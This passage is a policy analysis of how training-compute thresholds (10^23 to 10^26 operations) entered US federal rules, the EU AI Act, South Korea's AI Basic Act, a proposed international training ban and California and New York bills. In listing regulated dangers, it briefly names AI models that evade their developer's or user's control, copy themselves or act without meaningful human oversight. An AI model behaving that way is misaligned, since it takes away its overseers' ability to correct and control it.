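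On 29 January 2024, Commerce published its proposed regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It opens by describing hackers who rent American servers to steal data, spy or attack critical infrastructure, then move to new servers before investigators can identify them. Officials had been working on this problem before anyone proposed a compute threshold. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21. Biden's order then added AI training to the unfinished rule.

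This is one of the clearest examples of coupling. An agency was already working on a rule about hackers when a new order arrived with a deadline, and the threshold was added to a problem that others had defined without it. The two were related, since a hacker could in principle rent computers to train a model that automates attacks. But the proposal offers no evidence that any hacker had done so, and someone who can afford a 10^26 run has little in common with the customers it describes, who open temporary accounts and abandon them.

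Commerce officials defined the models of concern by what they could do rather than simply copying the number. Examples included finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords, and spreading disinformation. Under the proposal, the Secretary would later publish technical conditions, which might include an amount of pre-training compute. But the proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which is much broader than pre-training, so officials had not settled which operations would count.

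Under the proposal, cloud companies would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP address, and verify the identity of foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer's business. They would also report a training run if they knew of it or knew it was highly likely to happen. Commerce had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

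### Counting models for the defence industry

Commerce began collecting reports from AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed making the reporting permanent. Companies would report every quarter on their activities above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had reported no changes seven times in a row.

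Because the authority came from the Defense Production Act, officials had to justify the reports as a way of keeping the armed forces supplied. The Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) begins with the makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software, who already use AI and might benefit from more capable models. To make sure these manufacturers could get such models, the government needed to know how many companies were developing them and whether it should "stimulate development". The notice then discusses models that behave unreliably and models that enemies could disable. The possibility that adversaries or terrorists might use a model to develop weapons comes last.

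The threshold does not suit the first of these purposes. Officials who wanted to know which AI models defence manufacturers could use would need to count the many smaller models that can run on a drone or in a radar system. A survey restricted to training runs above 10^26 would have missed every model released by September 2024, as far as outsiders can tell. The threshold suits the last purpose better, because new dangerous abilities were most likely to appear in the largest models.

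Officials probably cared mainly about dangerous models and wrote the supply argument to satisfy the statute. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it emphasised safety, protection against cyberattacks and the risk of misuse. Changing a justification to fit the available law is ordinary legal drafting, but it makes the garbage-can evidence harder to interpret, because the written problem can change a great deal while the drafters keep the same aim.

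The notice kept the order's technical conditions and invited comments on them. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, and the rule had gone no further when Biden left office.

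### Investment in Chinese AI companies

The Treasury Department was working on a separate problem, American investment in Chinese technology. Biden had signed Executive Order 14105 on the subject in August 2023, two months before the AI order. He was concerned that American investors gave Chinese companies management advice, contacts and easier access to other investors as well as money, and that this could help China develop military, intelligence, surveillance and cyberattack capabilities. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and like the cloud provisions, it relied on emergency powers.

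The Treasury's final rule, issued in October 2024, sets three compute thresholds for AI:

- An American who invests in a Chinese company developing an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.
- The rule prohibits the investment if the system uses more than 10^25 operations.
- For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, the prohibition starts at 10^24.

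None of these figures matches the AI order's threshold for the same kind of model. The general prohibition begins at 10^25, a tenth of the order's 10^26, and the biological one begins at 10^24, ten times the order's 10^23. The ratio between the general and biological thresholds fell from a thousand to ten, although the two rules describe biological models in almost the same words. Neither set of figures came with a calculation of how much compute makes a biological model dangerous.

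The Treasury compared alternatives in its mid-2024 proposal, which offered the public three possible thresholds for the general prohibition (10^24, 10^25 and 10^26), three for notification and two for the biological prohibition. Officials chose the middle option, 10^25, for the general prohibition and the lowest for notification. A general prohibition set at 10^26 would have had almost no effect, because Chinese developers were training with much less compute.

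For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An American buying a stake in a company developing such a model would have to notify the Treasury, but the model's training compute would be below the threshold for prohibiting the deal.

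The rule also prohibits investment in AI systems intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, whatever their training compute, and requires notification for some others, such as systems intended for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. The compute thresholds cover general-purpose models, whose later uses an investor cannot know. Of the federal rules of this period, this one shows the most evidence that officials chose the number to fit their problem.

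### Exporting a model's weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which used 10^26 again but with a much stricter consequence. The rule mainly restricted the worldwide sale of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send certain model weights abroad. Weights are the parameters a model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the control as covering closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 operations.

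The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justified the controls as necessary for national security and foreign policy. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim more concretely as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accept security conditions have the best models and the chips to train them.

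The executive order had used 10^26 as an initial filter, requiring companies that crossed it to provide information. Under the export rule, a company that crossed it needed the government's permission to move its own model, unless an exception applied. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds does not cover this use, because the export rule required no later test of whether a model was dangerous.

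Officials exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Anyone can download an open model, so restricting a weaker closed one would protect nothing.

### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. The revocation ended the reporting duties and removed the AI instructions that the two Commerce proposals were meant to carry out.

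Some powers remained because they came from other orders. A 2012 order still lets Commerce demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act, and Trump's 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers also survived. Neither order requires a compute threshold, but officials could use one again without a new law.

The Treasury's investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, has outlasted the better-known threshold it partly resembles because it rested on the August 2023 order, which Trump left in place. In December 2025, Congress gave the programme a statutory basis and told the Treasury to write new regulations.

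The control on model weights also survived at first, because it was based on export law. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. American companies and allied governments had protested, mostly over the limits on chips. The announcement covered the weights control too, but there is little sign that officials rejected 10^26 as a measure of dangerous models. The control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

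Whether a rule survived thus depended more on having a statute or an older order behind it than on the quality of its threshold. The government also remained interested in the most capable models. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" for voluntary national-security oversight without requiring a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked.

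### The 2026 rule on renting chips

In a November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department formally removed the weights control and restricted how much computing power Chinese companies can rent outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, explains the gap this restriction was meant to close. The bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could lawfully rent one in another country.

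Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new control requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

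Total processing performance (TPP) is a speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, each with half as many bits, so its TPP is the same. Unlike a training-compute total, TPP therefore does not depend on the precision a developer chooses.

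The new threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation they would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^24 in a hundred days. Reaching 10^26, the old American threshold, would take them more than ten years. The rule therefore applies to customers whose capacity is far too small to train a model with that much compute in any useful time.

It also applies to the capacity a data centre provides, not to a model, so it doesn't matter whether the customer trains a model, runs a finished one for millions of users, or leaves the chips idle. The rule therefore covers the computation used to answer people's requests, which the 2023 order left out. However, a customer could stay below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several unlinked data centres. Splitting the chips this way would make it difficult to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data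 constantly, but it would matter much less for running finished models.

This brought export officials back to the kind of measure they had used for supercomputers. The 2026 rule partly fixes the clustering problem by adding up the chips and treating linked data centres as one. Officials still use TPP for individual chips. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider, case by case, applications to sell China certain chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit the H100 falls under.

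The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the problem as companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Capacity is a reasonable measure for this because those restrictions limit chips. The bureau also stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen such an arrangement before.

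The table lists the federal rules and proposals in order. Powers of ten are total training operations unless marked as a speed.

| Rule or proposal | Number | Problem stated in its text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting duties (October 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Keeping safe and reliable AI available for national defence; models that help with weapons or cyberattacks or evade human control | Revoked January 2025 |
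| Cloud customer proposal (January 2024) | Left to a later decision; the order's interim figure was 10^26 on a cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Foreign hackers using American servers | Not finalised before the order's repeal |
| Reporting proposal (September 2024) | 10^26; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Supply, reliability and security of AI for the defence industry; misuse by adversaries | Not finalised before the order's repeal |
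| Treasury investment rule (October 2024) | 10^23 to notify; 10^25 prohibited; 10^24 prohibited for mainly biological data | American investment that helps China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyberattack capabilities | In force since January 2025; Congress has ordered new regulations |
| Export control on closed model weights (January 2025) | 10^26 | National security and foreign policy | Unenforced from May 2025; removed November 2026 |
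| Remote access rule (November 2026) | 12 million TPP, a measure of speed | Use of foreign data centres to get around chip controls | In force |

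## How did the EU settle on 10^25, and what did others choose?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no compute threshold and almost nothing about general-purpose models. It regulated AI according to its use. Screening job applicants counted as a high-risk use, so a company selling software for it would have had strict duties, while the developer of a model inside that software would only have had to cooperate with the seller. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written soon after the final negotiations, explains that the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, such as ones that classify images.

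The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, changed its approach with each presidency, which rotates between countries every six months. In late 2021 Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. In 2022 France's presidency extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems used in high-risk settings. The governments agreed a common position along these lines on 6 December 2022 and left the details to later legislation. A developer could have avoided these duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

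OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and by January it had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament was behind the Council, so it had time to react. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first version of the Act to use the term "foundation model", meaning a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. Parliament wanted every developer of such a model to identify and limit foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, however the model was later used.

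The dispute was over how to share responsibility between companies that develop models and companies that build products on them, and neither position used training compute.

### The threshold enters the negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission began negotiating the final text in June 2023, in meetings called trilogues. Spain, which held the Council presidency from July, proposed a compute threshold in a 17 October note to national ambassadors. The note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sketched three groups of duties. All foundation models would have basic documentation duties. "Very capable" models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not be fully understood, would have more duties, as would general-purpose systems with a very large number of users. The suggested thresholds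 for those systems were 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

The presidency said it wanted to use compute because nobody yet had tools to predict or measure such models' capabilities, and researchers had turned to proxies instead. It warned that the compute proxy came from "very recent research and calculations based solely on large language models". It suggested setting the threshold at the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the Act would cover the most advanced models when it took effect. Its note also mentioned two other measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model.

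This was two weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so the Spanish officials did not take the idea from the order. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the suggestion to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and also points to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper whose lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked there. The evidence for crediting the Centre is thin, because the article supports it only with a study of how training compute had grown over time. But the proposal closely resembles the July paper, since both use compute as a stand-in for abilities that nobody can yet measure.

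Companies objected at once. Google argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a paper for the negotiators, that more compute produces a more capable model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, but developers change all three constantly. It gave the example of two models trained with equal compute, one on carefully checked data with continuous safety testing and the other with neither. Both would fall on the same side of any threshold, but the first would be much safer. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, though it admitted that the field had no established tests.

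Google had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and its own alternative was not ready to use. But it also made a point close to the garbage-can theory when it complained that the negotiators had not identified a specific risk from general-purpose AI. It argued that they could not draft proportionate duties without identifying one.

The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, went further and denied any correlation between compute and capabilities. That claim was wrong, as even Google accepted an association between the two. The statement also confused total operations with operations per second. It proposed regulating by openness instead. Developers who published their models and documentation would have no further duties, while those who kept them private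 would need outside testing before release.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The trilogue of 24 October ended without agreement on foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules on the models themselves. The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported in *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* that the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical information about their models, and the law would focus on how people used AI systems. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported that the French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the compliance burden. By then the Commission and the Spanish presidency both favoured two levels of duties.

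Technical talks on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models*. The next trilogue was on 6 December. On 28 November the presidency sent the ambassadors another Council of the European Union note with the same title as October's. Under this note, a model would pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that when the ambassadors met on 1 December, France was still the firmest opponent of strict rules, while other countries were more flexible.

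By 6 December the number had fallen to 10^25. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) contains the new figure, and Open Future's news summary, *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), confirms that the negotiators kept it in their provisional agreement. They concluded a deal on the whole Act on 8 December. The table compares the two drafts with the final law.

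| | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 10,000 business users | Also triggers a presumption | No longer a trigger | One of several criteria in an annex |
| Who must evaluate their models | All developers of general-purpose models | Only developers of systemic-risk models | Only developers of systemic-risk models |
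| How the Commission changes the number | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |

The drafts contain no explanation for the tenfold drop in the threshold, but it looks like part of a bargain. Developers of ordinary models no longer had to evaluate them, while developers above the new threshold had to evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave and report their energy use. Parliament had wanted duties for all foundation models, so applying the stricter rules to more models may have made lighter rules for the rest easier to accept.

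Some outside groups wanted the threshold lower still. *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, recommended stricter duties from 10^24 operations. It estimated that even Parliament's strictest proposals would cost only 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26. At 10^21, the Act would have covered models far smaller than GPT-3. The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests that the negotiators had not calculated how much compute makes a model dangerous.

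The negotiators seem to have decided which models to cover and then looked for a number. The European Commission explains in a Q&A that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model at this level costs tens of millions of euros. A threshold of 10^25 covered GPT-4, which was already on the market, while the American threshold of 10^26 was higher than the training compute of any released model. The American number would have better suited the October plan, which was to target the best models expected in 2024 and 2025.

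The definition of systemic risk changed in the same eight days. The November draft defined it as serious damage to "products, capital and services" and to society, including national security and public health. The December draft defined it as effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights, and added a long explanatory list that included major accidents, help with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination. Even a small model can discriminate, though a model's ability to help with a weapon may grow with its training compute.

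*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that the Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced models, yet most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in its smaller predecessors. The article also finds the definitions circular, because systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which are defined as the capabilities of the most advanced models.

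Late in the negotiations, officials attached an existing solution to a list of problems that was still changing, much as the garbage-can theory would predict. However, they had considered other measures, adjusted the threshold, and given developers and the Commission ways to depart from it, which suggests they knew its weaknesses.

### How Article 51 works

Under the final law, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable tests. Because such tests were immature, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations.

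The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies usually plan their compute in advance, so the deadline can fall before training ends. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this process to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large online companies contest their designation as "gatekeepers".

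A developer therefore has to argue about risk, although the presumption is about capability. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and gets poor results can show that the model is weak, which is a good reason to think it poses little risk. A company with a very capable model and strong safeguards has a harder case, because it would have to persuade the Commission that safeguards count as a characteristic of the model.

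The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the criteria, lists factors including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The criteria keep the November draft's figure of 10,000 business users. Compute is therefore an automatic trigger at 10^25 and one factor among several below it.

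Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which it writes and which Parliament or the Council can block. The governments had preferred implementing acts, which give committees of national officials more say, but the presidency expected to have to make concessions to Parliament.

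The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says officials should add benchmarks to it. It also says the thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. That is a much higher standard than Heim and Koessler's initial filter has to meet.

The European Commission's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25, with no amendment marked. It gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, including the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that came into force that day. Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to aim at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Following that advice would mean raising the threshold, because more than 20 models had already passed 10^25 by the middle of 2025. Improving algorithms, however, are a reason to lower it.

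### Two more uses for compute

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission published guidelines on who had to follow them, which used compute in two more ways.

The EU also uses training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes criticism of the Act's own definition for relying on vague phrases such as "significant generality". Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication, and a model above 10^23 that can do just one narrow task does not count.

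The Commission had suggested 10^22 in a consultation paper earlier that year. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares that paper with the final guidelines, notes that the Commission changed its position on several points. The tenfold increase after a few months of consultation suggests that officials were again looking for a level that would cover the right group of models.

The Act's preamble offers a different indicator, under which a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. By the short formula, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, more than Apertus's developers used for a model 70 times larger. Many models that meet the preamble's size test will therefore fall below 10^23 operations, though GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times that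 much.

The second new use of training compute was to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider, the Act's word for a developer with legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the duties for such models can apply too. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

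Few companies will meet this test by ordinary fine-tuning. In the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, fine-tuning took 14% of the original compute. The rule also produces an odd result for very large models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by the short formula, and a third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. A company could continue training that model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which alone would exceed the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider under the one-third rule.

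The EU thus uses training compute to measure three different things:

| Question | Figure | What compute stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a general-purpose model? | 10^23 | How many kinds of task it can do |
| Does it pose systemic risk? | 10^25 | How close it is to the most advanced models |
| Who answers for a modified model? | One third of the original's compute | How much the modifier has changed it |

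Evidence that compute works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for the others. For instance, bigger training runs generally produce more capable models, but someone modifying a model can change its behaviour considerably with little compute.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published the same month, to show that they comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

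### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires companies to manage the risks of "high-performance" AI, which the decree defines. According to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry's notice for the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in the American order that Trump had revoked a year earlier.

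The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, lists conditions for the Korean law's duties that include compute, the use of state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model above 10^26 may therefore escape the duties if it doesn't meet the other conditions. Under the EU law, by contrast, a model above 10^25 is subject to that law's duties unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

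Companies that meet the criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and protect its users. The ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year. The decree uses different criteria, revenue and number of users, to decide which foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative. A company must do so if its annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI services earn at least 10 billion won, or a million people in Korea use them each day.

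Jie (2026) reported in the *Korea Herald* article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korean officials called the safety duties a world first. The claim is hard to accept, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had begun to apply five months earlier. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, had criticised the draft decree's compute threshold as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and wanted officials to judge systems by their performance.

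### A ceiling on training

Some campaigners want governments to ban training above a certain amount of compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to escape human control, published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposal with the same ceiling.

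At 10^24, the ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of South Korea's. It would have prevented the training of Apertus and DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-3 would have needed only monitoring. A legal filter can miss some dangerous models because regulators have other ways to catch them, but a ban's ceiling has to prevent them from being trained. The ceiling therefore needs a wide margin, because better algorithms would make the models trained below it more capable each year.

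A low ceiling is also harder to enforce. At 40% utilisation, about 290 H100 chips can complete 10^24 operations in a hundred days, while 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips. Three chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in the same time. Inspectors would have to track equipment that many universities and small companies own, whereas the regulators enforcing the European and Korean rules need to watch only a few of the world's largest developers.

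## How did US states and Congress take over the number?

In February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed his order, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in the state, so it can regulate them without federal action. Wiener's bill took its central definition from the order, and both texts set the threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

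### What the states copied and what they left out

The words "integer or" make the copying easy to trace. Developers train large models almost entirely in floating-point arithmetic, so a legislator starting from scratch would have had little reason to mention integers. Yet the phrase also appears in California's later SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act, whose first version gave it in brackets as an example of "computational operations". California enacted SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the order, so the state was repeating a federal definition that was no longer in force.

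Copying a definition can be good drafting, because companies then have only one to follow, but the states copied selectively. Biden's order also had a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, the only threshold that federal officials had adjusted for a particular danger. None of the California or New York texts includes it, though all of them name biological weapons among the harms they aim to prevent. The protein model xTrimoPGLM, which was above the order's biological threshold, is far below every state's.

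The table compares the main state texts.

| Law or bill | Which developers it covers | Harm it names | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | In force |
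| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or distilling one for over $5 million | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Amended before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Those spending at least $100 million a year on computing power for their models | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Not enacted |

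### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 added a condition that Biden's order lacked. A model counted only if the computing power used to train it would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The condition reassured small companies that the bill did not concern them, but in 2024 it changed very little. At the price implied by *Frontier AI Regulation*, about 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 10^26 operations already cost about that much. The two conditions separate only as computing gets cheaper:

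effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million × operations per dollar)

The bill's $100 million cost condition would have raised the compute threshold automatically as computing got cheaper. Once a dollar bought 2 × 10^18 operations, a model would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. Export officials, by contrast, had to keep raising their supercomputer limits by hand. A state agency could have changed the bill's compute figure starting in 2027, but the $100 million would have stayed in the law.

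Developers above the threshold would have had much heavier duties than under Biden's reporting rule. They would have had to follow a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, they would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in 2026. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes a model might commit with little human oversight.

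Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

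Newsom objected to using training compute as a proxy for danger. That is a good reason not to treat models below the threshold as safe, but a weaker reason to have no rule at all, since a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still catch others. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, so he also had political reasons to veto it. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that academic experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, would help the state develop its own approach.

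### The same number in a lighter law

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 threshold. The experts he had appointed had published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. They judged training compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but advised combining it with others. Their advice nearly answered the objection in his veto message, because it kept the size test without relying on it alone.

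Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan a public computing cluster. In July, with the bill already moving through the legislature, he drew on the experts' report to add a requirement that the largest companies disclose their safety practices, as his office explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The change made SB 53 a frontier-model bill and revived a proposal that had failed on its own the year before.

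The threshold became more important as legislators narrowed the bill. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes made since July to satisfy opponents. Legislators removed the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue test for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also excluded every model below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. That left changes to the Legislature, with yearly advice from the state's technology department.

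The committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, since the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. That only partly fits the garbage-can theory's emphasis on deadlines, because the number had been in public debate for two years and legislators used the rush to settle how much would depend on it. They used the threshold to limit the law's reach as part of a bargain, which had little to do with how well compute tracks danger.

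The final law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California's total also includes the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is broader than the pre-training total that Heim and Koessler recommended.

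A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, summarise those assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 leaves the company to set its own safety standards and penalises it for breaking or misrepresenting them.

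A company can avoid some or all of the duties by falling below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. A firm with no revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and have only the lighter duties. A firm with $50 billion in revenue would have none if its largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations. The revenue test is an entity-based rule, which means it depends on the company rather than on any one model.

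SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (not counting falls in share prices), in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. These are essentially the three dangers in Biden's order, so the states took over its list of dangers as well as its compute threshold.

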